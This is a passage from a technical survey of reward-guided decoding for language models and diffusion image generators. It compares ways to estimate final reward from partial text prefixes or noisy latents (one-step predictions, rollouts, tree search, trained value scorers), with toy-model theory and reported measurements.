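(1/λ) · log E[exp(λ r(x)) | z_t] ≈ E[r(x) | z_t] ≈ r(E[x | z_t]).

The first step replaces the soft value with the plain average reward, which undervalues latents with a small chance of an excellent result. The second moves the average inside the reward model, so r scores one average image instead of many possible images. In practice, the network's estimate of that average image is imperfect, which adds a third approximation.

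Rashid and colleagues' argument applies here almost unchanged. Training a reward model on clean images doesn't constrain how it scores blurred averages.

CARDS scores text at natural breaks, which have no obvious counterpart in diffusion. A sentence can end after ten tokens, but the whole picture sharpens gradually, so the program can only wait for the noise to fall before scoring it. By then it has spent more computation on the candidates it will drop.

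### Finishing the output first

A reward model is on firmer ground with finished outputs, so a program can complete the unfinished one and score the result. With M rollouts x_1, …, x_M from the same state, the estimate of the soft value is

V̂ = (1/λ) · log[ (1/M) · ∑ exp(λ r(x_m)) ].

Suppose λ = 1 and two rollouts from one latent have rewards of 0 and 2. The estimate is log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43. Adding a third rollout with a reward of 0 lowers the estimate to about 1.14. The estimate converges to the true soft value as the number of rollouts, M, grows.

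Completing the output removes the mismatch between the reward model and its input, but a single rollout gives a noisy estimate. The estimate is that rollout's reward, so it varies as much as the final rewards do. It is also biased as an estimate of the soft value, because on average it equals the mean reward.

#### Look-ahead in text

Full rollouts take a lot of computation for text if the program needs a score for every candidate token. If the program writes a 128-token reply, with ten candidates at each position and one rollout per candidate, the average rollout is about 64 tokens long, so the program generates roughly 81,000 extra tokens.

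Look-ahead decoding shortens the rollouts. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a method called Transfer-Q extended each of ten candidates by 20 tokens and kept the one with the highest reward. It took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while ARGS took 7.7 seconds. Transfer-Q beat DPO on only 31% of prompts and ARGS on only 24%. A likely reason is that the text is usually still incomplete after 20 more tokens, so the reward model again has to judge a fragment.

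#### One-step predictions, single rollouts and trees

Jain and colleagues measured how far the one-step clean prediction is from the truth at each noise level. They used a small diffusion model for points in a plane drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. The predictions were fairly accurate at low noise, became worse as the noise increased and were close to random at the highest level.

A perfect denoiser at that level would instead return nearly the same point every time, the centre of the data, so the randomness may come from the network's errors. Many older diffusion models predict the noise, and the formula for the clean prediction divides by the strength of the remaining signal. When little signal is left, this division magnifies small errors. The rectified-flow formula ẑ_0 = z_t − t · v has no such division, so current flow models may be less affected.

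In the same setting, Jain and colleagues ran 1,000 rollouts from each noisy state to closely approximate its true soft value. They compared this approximation with the score of the one-step prediction and with the reward of a single complete rollout. Both estimates had high bias and variance, and both generally became worse at higher noise.

Their own method, Diffusion Tree Sampling, combines many rollouts. It stores latents in a tree in which each link is one denoising step, and repeats four operations:

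1. Selection: start at the root and choose one child after another, each with probability proportional to exp(λ V̂), until a latent has room for another child.
2. Expansion: denoise that latent by one step with fresh noise, which gives a new child. Latents that the program visits more often may have more children.
3. Rollout: run the generator from the new child to a finished image, and add every latent on the way to the tree.
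4. Backup: score the image and update all the estimates on its path, from the last latent to the first. Each parent's new estimate is the soft average of its children's, by the formula for V̂ above.

Every estimate comes from the rewards of finished images, so the reward model never has to score a blurred prediction. Each finished image also improves the estimates at all noise levels on its path, including the early ones, where one-step predictions are least reliable. As the number of repetitions grows, the distribution of sampled images converges to the tilted distribution. In the two-dimensional test, after a million runs of the denoising network, the tree's estimates had lower bias and variance than the one-step score and the single rollout.

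Those tests are weak evidence of how large the advantage is for photographs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Jain and colleagues used a search variant that always follows the most promising branch, with a bonus for rarely visited branches. It matched the rewards of best-of-n with up to five times less computation. When the reward was an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, a particle method reached higher scores than the tree search, but optimizing for the reward visibly distorted its images.

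The tree needs a stochastic sampler, since a deterministic one would give each latent only one child. Its rollouts must also run largely in sequence, although the program can batch latents at the same noise level. Once the tree exists, drawing more images from it takes almost no compute.

#### A few denoising steps

Diffusion allows a compromise that text does not. The program can finish the image in a few large steps instead of the usual number of small ones. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* scores intermediate latents this way in order to train an image generator. From noise time t, the method takes K equal, deterministic steps to zero:

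z_{s−t/K} = z_s − (t/K) · v(z_s, s), starting at s = t.

K = 1 gives the one-step clean prediction. With larger K, the network can revise its prediction, so the result looks less like an average and more like a particular image. Look-ahead in diffusion saves computation by taking larger steps, so the reward model gets a whole but rough image, whereas look-ahead in text saves computation by stopping early, which leaves the reward model with a fragment.

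The paper recommends K = 5, but its evidence is mixed. The main text says that one to three steps give noisy rewards and weaken training, while the appendix finds similar training progress and running time for two, five and eight steps. The experiments also concern training, where errors in individual scores can average out over many updates. If a program drops a seed because of one bad score, later scores can't correct the error.

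Each score with K = 5 needs up to five runs of the generator's network, while the one-step prediction needs none beyond the normal sampling run. The paper reports that generation took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as without intermediate scores, but its timings with ImageReward show a larger increase, from 7.9 to 29.8 seconds per training iteration.

With a deterministic sampler, completing the image at the normal step size gives the exact final reward but saves no computation, because it runs the rest of the generation. Few-step completion is useful only if scoring the rough images ranks the candidates in nearly the same order as scoring the finished ones.

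### Training a scorer

The third option is to train a network to predict the final reward from the unfinished output. The compute-heavy rollouts are then needed only during training, and each later score takes a single pass through the network.

The usual training method is regression with a squared-error loss. Suppose a state s leads to a random final reward R, and the network's forecast for s is f. Its expected loss at that state is

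E[(f − R)² | s] = (f − E[R | s])² + Var(R | s).

The second term does not depend on f, so the loss is smallest when f = E[R | s], the average final reward. Training does not require that average as a target. If one state has led to rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the single forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.5. For the same reason, a denoiser's clean prediction is an average image, but here the network averages rewards, so no reward model has to score a blurred image.

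#### Prefix scorers

FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021, steers text towards an attribute such as a formal style. It relies on Bayes' rule:

p(y | prefix, attribute) ∝ p(y | prefix) · p(attribute | prefix + y).

The first factor comes from the language model, and the second from a classifier that learns from prefixes to predict whether the complete text will have the attribute. The rule is exact for this kind of goal when the reward is the log-probability of the attribute and λ = 1. The soft value of a prefix is then the log-probability that its completion will have the attribute, as Uehara and colleagues show for the equivalent case in diffusion.

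Mudgal and colleagues extended this approach to general rewards and called it Controlled Decoding. They train a prefix scorer V_θ with one of two losses. The first, CD-FUDGE, uses texts from the unmodified language model and regresses the score of every prefix on the reward of its complete text:

½ · ∑ (V_θ(prefix) − r(complete text))², summed over the prefixes of the text.

Because of the decomposition above, training on this loss provably leads, under some regularity conditions, to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which would compare V_θ with the true values.

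Their other loss, CD-Q, replaces the final reward with a one-step target:

target = ∑ p(y | prefix) · V_θ(prefix + y), summed over all next tokens y.

CD-Q uses the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the language model's probabilities. The training target for each prefix is the network's own estimate of that average, except at the end marker, where the target is the actual reward. Because the formula includes the language model's probabilities, the training texts can come from any source. The target is also less noisy because it averages over next tokens instead of relying on the one ending that happened to occur. However, an error in the network's late scores can spread to earlier ones through the targets.

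Mudgal and colleagues use the scorer either to weight single tokens or to choose between blocks of text. With text length as the reward, blockwise CD-Q matched best-of-50 with only six candidates per block. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse, and its length predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's when tested on complete texts.

Length is unusually easy to forecast, and the results were weaker for human preferences. In the main tests on helpful and harmless replies and on summaries, blockwise decoding improved on the unsteered model but did not match best-of-n. The prefix scorers' lower accuracy may explain part of the gap. On pairs of complete replies, the original reward model agreed with the human choice 71% of the time and both prefix scorers agreed 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A trained scorer can therefore be less accurate than the original reward model even on finished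 texts, which should be the easiest to score.

Rashid and colleagues propose a smaller change, training the reward model on pairs of prefixes. Each prefix gets the label of its complete reply, so the first ten tokens of the preferred reply count as better than the first ten of the other. Individual labels are often meaningless, because two replies may begin equally well. With enough data, though, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how likely the reply that continues one prefix is to be preferred to the reply that continues the other. These scores depend on how the replies in the preference data continue, and the language model being steered may continue differently.

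The same caution applies to reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which learns from human-labelled texts. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) shows that when a prefix occurs in several labelled texts, RAD's squared-error loss drives its score towards a weighted average of their labels. That average equals the prefix's value only if the texts are typical of the generator's output.

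#### One pass for every candidate token

A prefix scorer of the usual kind needs a separate evaluation for every candidate token. Troshin and colleagues avoid this by computing a vector h from the prefix once, and then scoring any next token y from h and the token's own vector e(y):

score(y) = h · w + h · W e(y),

where w and W are learned. The first term scores the prefix, and the second scores the change that the token would bring. The saving limits which patterns of scores the network can represent. A rule that forbids many specific pairs of first name and surname, for example, may be too complicated for it. In tests on avoiding toxic language and on controlling sentiment, the fast version performed about as well as the slow one.

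GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, also scores all next tokens in one pass, by giving the reward model the form of a language model. The reward of a complete reply is a sum of token scores:

r(reply) = ∑ log π_r(y_i | prompt, y_1, …, y_{i−1}).

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and compares only the sums for complete replies. To generate text, the program samples each token in proportion to p · π_r^{1/β}. Because π_r assigns probabilities, the probability of a prefix must equal the total probability of all replies that begin with it. The scores of complete replies therefore determine the scores of prefixes, which cannot be arbitrary in the way that Rashid and colleagues describe.

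Summing over replies still does not give the soft value, because it counts every possible continuation once, including those the generator would almost never write. The soft value weights each continuation by the generator's probability of writing it. GenARM nevertheless did well in the paper's tests, where GPT-4 preferred it to ARGS on 65% of prompts and preferred ARGS on 26%. GPT-4 also preferred GenARM to CARDS by 55% to 40%, and to DPO by 48% to 45%.

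#### Process reward models

Process reward models score solutions that have distinct steps, such as mathematical proofs or calculations. They take the problem and the solution so far, and return a score for the latest step. Their training labels can come from people who mark each step as right or wrong, or from a program that completes the solution many times from each step and records how often it reaches the correct answer.

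The share of successful completions estimates a step's value when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while a human mark records whether the step is valid. These can differ, because a language model may get stuck after a valid step or recover from an invalid one. Both kinds of scorer benefit from natural breaks, since a step is a complete thought. Li and colleagues note that process reward models are usually not designed for general human preferences, where replies have no steps to mark as right or wrong.

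A person can check a line of algebra, but can't tell whether a partly denoised latent is a correct step towards an image of three apples. Scorers for diffusion are therefore trained on labels from finished images.

#### Scorers for noisy latents

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a network that reads the noisy latent, the noise time and the prompt, and estimates the expected final reward. The loss is the same as in text:

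(V_θ(z_t, t, prompt) − r(finished image))².

By the decomposition above, the best forecast is the average reward of the images the latent may turn into. To learn the soft value, the network would have to predict exp(λ r) instead of r. With a large λ, a few high-reward images would dominate the loss, a problem that text scorers share.

The obvious source of training data is the generator. The program runs the generator, stores the intermediate latents and scores the final image. Another method takes less compute and starts from a finished image. The program encodes the image as a clean latent z_0, computes its reward once, chooses a noise time t and mixes in fresh noise to get z_t, as in the generator's own training. The pair of z_t and the reward becomes a training example. One scored image can supply examples at every noise level without running the generator.

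Real images can stand in for generated ones because of how diffusion models learn. Uehara and colleagues state the aim of training as a denoising process whose latents have the same distribution at each noise level as noised training images. For the regression, the latents and the finished images must also occur together with the right frequencies. Given a noised latent z_t, Bayes' rule says that the probability of a particular clean latent z_0 behind it is proportional to

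p(z_0) · q(z_t | z_0),

where p(z_0) is its frequency in the data and q is the probability that adding noise turns z_0 into z_t. A stochastic sampler that exactly reverses the noising process draws its final image from this same distribution. The average reward over noised real images is then also the average reward over the sampler's completions.

Cutting a finished text into prefixes and adding noise to a finished image both turn one scored output into many training examples. Cutting gives correct training pairs whenever the texts come from the generator, but adding noise has three further requirements or risks.

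The sampler has to be random in the right way. With a deterministic sampler, each latent leads to a single final image, whose reward may differ a lot from the average the network learned. A network could in principle learn from stored deterministic runs instead, but at high noise it would have to compute the result of the whole generation in one pass.

The generator also has to produce images like the real ones. Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the prompt and moves images away from the training data. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, guidance raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.28 to 0.63. Adding noise to finished images from the guided generator would reduce this mismatch, but each image would have to be generated first.

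Finally, the network has to learn to judge images. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) argues that a scorer for noisy latents trained from scratch would need substantial data and computation to match existing image reward models. The paper instead joins part of the diffusion network to an existing reward model.

*VaLoP* also uses such a learned value, but evaluates it one sampler step ahead, where there is less noise and so less of the output is undecided. It then translates the value's gradient back to the current latent.

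### What each score costs

| Strategy | State | Estimate | Work per score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score what exists | Prefix | r(prefix) | One reward-model pass | Judges a fragment as a full reply |
| Score what exists | Latent | r(D(ẑ_0)) | One decoder pass and one reward-model pass | Judges a blurred average |
| Finish first | Prefix | Soft average over M rollouts | M completions and M reward-model passes | Varies between rollouts; short look-ahead still ends in a fragment |
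| Finish first | Latent | Soft average over M rollouts | M completions, decoder passes and reward-model passes | Varies between rollouts; large steps give a rough picture |
| Train a scorer | Prefix | V_θ(prefix) | One scorer pass | Less accurate than the reward model; training texts may be untypical |
| Train a scorer | Latent | V_θ(z_t, t) | One scorer pass, without decoding | The same, and a poor match for deterministic samplers |

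Earlier tokens in a text never change, which is an advantage the table does not show. A scorer that reads from left to right can store its results for them and process only the new ones. During training, it can also score all prefixes of a text in one pass, as Troshin and colleagues point out. A noisy latent changes everywhere at each step, so a scorer has to process the whole array again.

Scoring every candidate token can still take a lot of compute. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ARGS called the language model 128 times for a 128-token reply and the reward model 5,120 times, or 40 times per token. Best-of-20 called the language model 2,560 times and the reward model 20 times, while CARDS called them 833 and 39 times, respectively. The text reward models are often about as large as the language model, so a call to either takes roughly the same compute.

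Running times depend on more than the number of calls. Li and colleagues measured 239 minutes per hundred replies for ARGS and 76 for CARDS. Xu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 7.7 seconds per reply for ARGS and 87 for CARDS. GenARM took 7.3 seconds in the same comparison. Differences in batching, stored results and the number of candidates could explain the reversal, so neither set of timings reliably shows which method is faster.

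For images, scoring time depends mostly on the choice of reward model. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* scores every step, and with PickScore, scoring took 2.8 of the 24.4 seconds in each training iteration. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, it took 115 of 136 seconds, even with eight additional graphics processors. Steering methods usually score less often. At the interval that Singhal and colleagues used, even a large reward model runs at most five times per particle over 100 denoising steps.

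## Theory: how much a prefix or a noisy image can reveal

No scorer can predict more about the final reward than the unfinished output determines. Two toy models illustrate how this limit rises during generation. Both are simple enough to solve exactly, but real generators differ from them.

### Two toy models

In the text model, each of the L tokens adds an independent random amount to the reward, and all these amounts have the same variance. The score of a prefix is the sum over its first τ tokens. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, use this model to decide how early a program can drop weak candidates. If each token has variance 1, the partial sum has variance τ and the full sum has variance L. Their covariance is τ, because they share only the first τ tokens. The correlation is therefore

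τ/√(τ · L) = √(τ/L).

No scorer can do better here, since the prefix contains no information about the remaining tokens.

In the diffusion model, every entry of the clean latent is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of the entries. The sampler is stochastic and exactly reverses the noising process, so the noisy latent and the final one are related by the mixing rule z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε. For each entry, the covariance of z_t and z_0 is 1 − t, and the variance of z_t is (1 − t)² + t². The correlation between the early score and the final reward is then

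(1 − t)/√((1 − t)² + t²).

The one-step clean prediction is z_t times a constant, so scoring it gives this same correlation. Because the reward is linear, the reward of the average image equals the average reward, so no score based on z_t can do better.

| Progress | Text: √(τ/L) | Diffusion: (1 − t)/√((1 − t)² + t²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (τ = 0.2L; t = 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 50% (τ = 0.5L; t = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
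| 80% (τ = 0.8L; t = 0.2) | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When early scores and final rewards follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, keeping the candidate with the best early score gains, on average, ρ times as much as keeping the one with the best final reward. The best of four final rewards lies about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing at 20% progress gains 0.46 standard deviations in the text model and 0.25 in the diffusion model.

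Early on, the correlation is higher for text than for images because each written token counts in full, while the latent contains only a faint copy of every entry under strong noise. At 5% progress, the correlation is 0.22 for text and 0.05 for images. The order reverses late in the process, when little noise remains anywhere in the latent but the last fifth of the text is still unwritten.

The tie at the halfway point is a coincidence that depends on the chosen variance and on measuring progress in noise time. Samplers may also space their steps unevenly, so 20% of the noise time is not always 20% of the computation.

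### Coarse features before fine ones

Real images vary much more in some respects than in others. For a component of the latent with standard deviation s, the correlation becomes

ρ_s(t) = s(1 − t)/√(s²(1 − t)² + t²).

At t = 0.8, the correlation is 0.78 for a layout component with variance 25 (s = 5) and 0.05 for a texture component with variance 0.04 (s = 0.2). The noise is equally strong in both, but it hides the weaker texture component almost completely. The correlation is always 0.71 at t = s/(1 + s), the point where a feature emerges in the one-step prediction.

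Cheshmi and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the tokens in the text model. In the diffusion model, the same correlation requires 21% progress for the layout component, 57% for a component with variance 1 and 87% for texture. How early a program can score an image therefore depends heavily on what the reward measures. If layout and texture each supply half of the reward's variance, the correlation at t = 0.8 is 0.55, and nearly all of it comes from layout.

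Only variation among candidates for the same prompt matters here. If the prompt already fixes most of the layout, or the generator tends to produce similar compositions, s may be closer to 1 than to 5. Reducing s from 5 to 1 lowers the layout correlation at t = 0.8 from 0.78 to 0.24. Early scores could therefore be poor at separating seeds for one prompt even if they are good at separating images for different prompts.

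The effects of disturbances follow a similar pattern. Wang and Vastola derive how much a small push to the latent at time t changes the final image under a deterministic sampler. In the notation used here, the sampler multiplies the push by s/√(s²(1 − t)² + t²). Between t = 0.8 and t = 0.2, this factor falls from 3.9 to 1.25 for layout and rises from 0.25 to 0.78 for texture. Wang and Vastola use this result to explain the familiar observation that noise injected early in diffusion sampling changes the layout, while noise injected late changes the details.

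Trained generators broadly follow this order. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts the regions of the final image from the generator's internal activity and finds that the composition is mostly settled by t = 0.5.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. At step 6, accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint was already close to its later level. Accuracy on textures, clothing, hair and the exact identity of objects improved substantially at later steps.

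Object counts do not fit the division into coarse and fine. An extra apple is a fairly large feature, yet accuracy on counts rose sharply only between steps 13 and 21, possibly because a count depends on whether nearby shapes separate or merge, which a blurred cluster does not show. Yamamoto and colleagues also warn that accuracy may be low either because the activations lack the information or because their method of reading the activations fails to extract it.

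### When the latent already fixes the image

With a deterministic sampler, an ideal scorer would have a correlation of 1 from the start, so any shortfall lies in the scorer.

Wang and Vastola solve this case exactly for Gaussian data. Each component of the final latent equals the same component of the starting noise multiplied by s, if the mean is zero. Dividing the one-step prediction by that final value gives

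prediction/final value = s(1 − t)/√(s²(1 − t)² + t²) = ρ_s(t).

This is the same expression as the correlation above, but here it measures how much the prediction shrinks each component of the picture. At t = 0.8, a component with s = 1 appears at 24% of its final size.

If all components have the same variance, they all shrink by the same factor. A linear reward then ranks the candidates perfectly at any t below 1, even though the predictions are far too faint. At t = 1 the factor is zero, so all candidates tie. Changing only the sampler therefore raises the correlation at t = 0.8 from 0.24 to 1, with the same latents and scores.

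When the variances are unequal, the ranking is no longer perfect. Suppose the reward is the sum of layout and texture, each measured in its own standard deviations. Candidate A has a final layout value of 1 and a texture value of 0, and candidate B has 0 and 2, so B has the higher reward. At t = 0.8, however, the prediction shrinks layout to 78% of its final value and texture to 5%, so A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.10. Over many candidates, the correlation between predicted and final reward is 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the same reward under a stochastic sampler.

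In principle, a scorer could undo this by scaling each component back up, but in a real generator the network's own errors would probably swamp a texture signal at a twentieth of its final size.

A nonlinear reward can misrank unfinished candidates even when all variances are equal. Suppose an image's contrast x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. One candidate will end at 1 and another at 3, which is far too harsh. At t = 0.8, their predicted contrasts are shrunk toward the mean, to 0.24 and 0.73. The early scores are therefore −0.57 and −0.07, which favor the harsh image, while the final rewards are 0 and −4. This kind of shrinkage may contribute to the early preference for cartoonish pictures with strong edges that Yu and colleagues observed.

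With a stochastic sampler, the same two scores would rank the latents correctly on average, because fresh noise would bring most of their final images back towards the mean.

### Information present and information readable

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* predicted a rough layout from the generator's activity even during the first step, when the one-step prediction reveals almost nothing about the seed. The average overlap between predicted and actual regions, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area, was about 0.26. Part of this overlap could come from the prompt, which often implies where things go.

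To address the role of the prompt, Yamamoto and colleagues asked about details it leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is "capital letter a". Their activation reader answered more accurately than a vision-language model that saw the decoded one-step prediction. This held at every step tested, and the gap was particularly large at step 6. The activation reader did poorly when they withheld the activations or swapped them between images, so it was not just guessing likely answers.

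Some of the gap may come from training rather than from information missing in the picture, since the activation reader had trained on about 2.5 million question–answer pairs from such intermediate states and the vision-language model was a general one. Either way, a general vision-language model given an early prediction misses details that an activation reader can recover from the same step.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* compares two scorers that were both adapted to the latents. One joins a reward model to the diffusion network, and the baseline attaches it to the image autoencoder. With HPSv3 as the reward model, the first scorer matched human preferences in 85.0% of cases at a noise level of 0.1, 84.5% at 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.9, compared with 85.5% for the original HPSv3 on clean images. With another set of reward models, the baseline collapsed at high noise. Both scorers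 received equally noisy latents, so lost information cannot explain the collapse.

These tests compared finished images after adding noise to them. The images in such a benchmark may differ from each other more than images generated from different seeds for one prompt, so 75.7% is probably optimistic for ranking seeds.

A scorer can read every token of a text prefix and still may not be able to tell where it will lead. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example in which the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, solving a school mathematics problem, wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma. The continuation left out the birthday host and reached a wrong answer. When "invited" replaced the comma, the solution included the host and reached the right answer. Both openings are true and look equally good, so a scorer that judges only the text so far has little reason to prefer either.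 A scorer trained on the model's own completions might learn the difference. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not measure how common such cases are.

### The Jensen gap

With a nonlinear reward, scoring the average image introduces a bias called the Jensen gap. Suppose a clean value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the reward is its square. Both values have a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 1. But the one-step prediction is their average, 0, which has a reward of 0.

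For a smooth reward and a single component, the gap is approximately

E[r(z_0) | z_t] − r(ẑ_0) ≈ ½ · r″(ẑ_0) · Var(z_0 | z_t),

where r″ is the curvature of the reward. Scoring the prediction underrates a latent when the reward curves upwards, as the square does, and overrates it when the reward curves downwards. The gap shrinks as the noise falls, because the remaining uncertainty about z_0 shrinks too.

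An equal gap for every candidate would not change the ranking. This is what happens with Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, because the uncertainty then depends only on t. In the example with +1 and −1, the uncertainty also depends on the latent. The exact one-step prediction is

ẑ_0 = tanh((1 − t) z_t / t²).

At t = 0.5, a latent value of 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.76 and a score of 0.58. A latent value of 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.20 and a score of 0.04. Both will end with a reward of exactly 1, but the latent whose outcome is more certain scores higher.

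The same can happen with the prompt "three red apples on a blue plate". A latent may be equally compatible with three apples on the left of the plate and three on the right. The average of these two images shows six half-transparent apples, and a reward model that checks the count may give it a low score although both possible images are correct. Another latent may already lead to four apples in fixed positions. Its prediction is sharper and has only one apple too many, so it could get the higher score.

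The Jensen gap and the shrinkage under a deterministic sampler are separate errors. Averaging the rewards of many random completions removes the gap, but it would not identify the one image that a deterministic sampler will produce.

### Late reversals in text

A prefix has no such blur, because it is one definite text instead of an average of several. But the missing text can overturn a judgement of the prefix, as when a solution is correct for fifty lines and then states the wrong answer.

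The sum model rules this out because it assumes that no single token can cancel the contributions of all the others. A product model fits mathematics better. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each correct with probability 0.9, and the reward is 1 only if all ten are correct. The best possible scorer gives a prefix 0 if it contains a mistake, and otherwise 0.9 raised to the number of remaining steps. Its correlation with the final reward is 0.35 after two steps, 0.61 after five and 0.84 after eight, compared with 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89 in the sum model. If the reward depended only on a final token that the prefix did not help to predict, the correlation would stay at zero until the end.

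Cheshmi and colleagues prove a guarantee for early rejection that depends on the absence of such reversals. With N candidates, the probability of dropping the best one is at most

(N − 1) · exp(−Δ²/(4σ²)),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected early score and any other candidate's, and σ measures the noise. For eight candidates, a gap of 3σ gives a bound of 74%, which is of little use, while a gap of 5σ gives 1.4%. The proof also assumes that the expected early scores have the same order as the expected final ones. The paper names code that needs backtracking and creative writing as tasks where early scores may mislead.

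In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how suddenly the likely ending of a text can change, using GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. They generated one answer, went back to each token, substituted other likely tokens and completed the text many times from each. This gave them a distribution of final answers at every position, and they used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in it. In one question that required combining several facts, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the distribution shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. They found many such forking tokens, some of them punctuation marks or spaces.

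A score taken at token 33 of that answer would have been reasonable but misleading, because even a perfect estimate of the prefix's value is only an average over the possible continuations.

However, reversals usually happen earlier than the example of the wrong last line suggests. Bigelow and colleagues note that earlier tokens largely determine the last few. The mistake often happens in the middle, and the final answer follows from it. A scorer applied after that point can in principle detect the problem, if it recognises the mistake.

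### Smooth predictions and small details

The one-step prediction seems safer in this respect because it approaches the final image gradually. In the Gaussian model with a deterministic sampler, each component grows from zero to its full size. Wang and Vastola found a similar regularity in Stable Diffusion, where a mixture of the starting noise and the final latent, in proportions set by the noise schedule, explained 97.5% of the variance along the sampling path.

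That figure does not show how much a noisy image reveals about small details, because they contribute little to the total variance. A smooth change in the image can also cause an abrupt change in the reward.

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) shows that features of the output tend to be settled suddenly in both text generation and diffusion. Its theory considers what happens when a finished output is degraded, by adding noise to an image or cutting the last tokens off a text, and the generator completes it again. With a little noise, a picture of a tabby cat remains a tabby. With more, it may become another kind of cat, and with much more, a dog. The critical window for a feature is the range of degradation over which the regenerated output stops reliably keeping that feature.

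The main theorem states when one level of detail disappears and the next survives. Suppose degraded tabbies are nearly indistinguishable from degraded cats in general, with a total variation distance of at most ε. Suppose also that degraded cats remain almost completely distinct from everything else, at a distance of at least 1 − ε². Regenerating from a degraded tabby then gives a random cat, up to an error of

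ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the probability of all non-cats divided by the probability of cats. The proof uses no property specific to images or text, only that each degraded version depends on the previous one alone.

For two Gaussian clusters, Li, Karan and Chen find a critical window whose position depends on the distance between the clusters and whose width does not grow with the number of dimensions. A simplified version gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose a latent can end in only two ways, which differ by a distance d. The best guess from z_t is then correct with probability

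Φ((1 − t) d/(2t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability rises from 69% at t = d/(d + 1) to 98% at t = d/(d + 4).

Two layouts that differ by 2 units in each of 4,000 latent entries are about 126 apart. The guess improves from 69% to 98% between t = 0.99 and t = 0.97, which is less than one step in a run of 32 equal steps. On a sign that should read "OPEN", one missing stroke would turn the E into an F. If that stroke changes four entries by 2 units each, d is 4, and the same improvement happens between t = 0.8 and t = 0.5, or over about ten steps. If a fainter stroke changes each of the four entries by only half a unit, the improvement happens between t = 0.5 and t = 0.2.

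In this model, large features settle abruptly and very early, while small ones settle gradually and late. Text has no comparable order, because a fork can occur at any token. Li, Karan and Chen found critical windows in answers from three language models on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and these windows often coincided with mistakes.

The contrast between smooth images and abrupt text therefore holds best for rewards that depend on large features, such as composition. A reward based on the sign's text behaves much more like one based on whether a final answer is correct. While the stroke is undecided, the prediction shows it half-transparent and a text recogniser may read either letter, so a small change in opacity can flip the reward from 0 to 1. Errors also compound, as in the ten-step solution. If a sign contains 20 such details and each independently has a 90% chance of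 coming out right, the whole sign has only a 12% chance of being right.

For such rewards, little computation is left to save by the time the score is reliable. If the detail that determines the reward behaves like the texture component with s = 0.2, the correlation reaches 0.8 only at 87% progress. With equally spaced steps, dropping a candidate then saves at most 13% of its denoising steps.

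## Measurements: how well early scores predict final scores

To measure how well early scores predict final scores in real generators, researchers score each unfinished output, let the generator complete it, score the result with the same reward model and compare the two sets of scores. The measurements below all use off-the-shelf reward models, meaning ones that were not retrained for the kind of unfinished output they score.

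### Three measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the early and final scores follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variance in final scores that a straight-line forecast from the early scores explains.

Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ that counts tokens in a prefix) uses only the order of the candidates. For every pair, it asks whether the early and final scores put the same candidate ahead:

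Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four candidates form six pairs. If five pairs keep their order and one reverses, Kendall's τ is 4/6, or 0.67. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2.

The same data usually give a lower Kendall's τ than Pearson correlation. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the two are related by

Pearson = sin(π/2 · Kendall),

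so a Kendall's τ of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.71.

Recall is the chance that the candidate with the best final score survives an early cut. It matters most of the three when the program returns a single winner, because mistakes among the weak candidates then don't affect the result.

### Partial replies from language models

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, had the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 1,000 replies to one prompt about how to hack into someone's bank account. The reward model Mistral-7B-RM scored each reply after 256 tokens and again at the end. Replies with higher early scores tended to have higher final scores. The highest-scoring reply, a refusal, scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end, while a reply that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Stopping every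 reply that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the highest-scoring reply and avoided generating about 85% of the tokens, but that threshold can't be known in advance.

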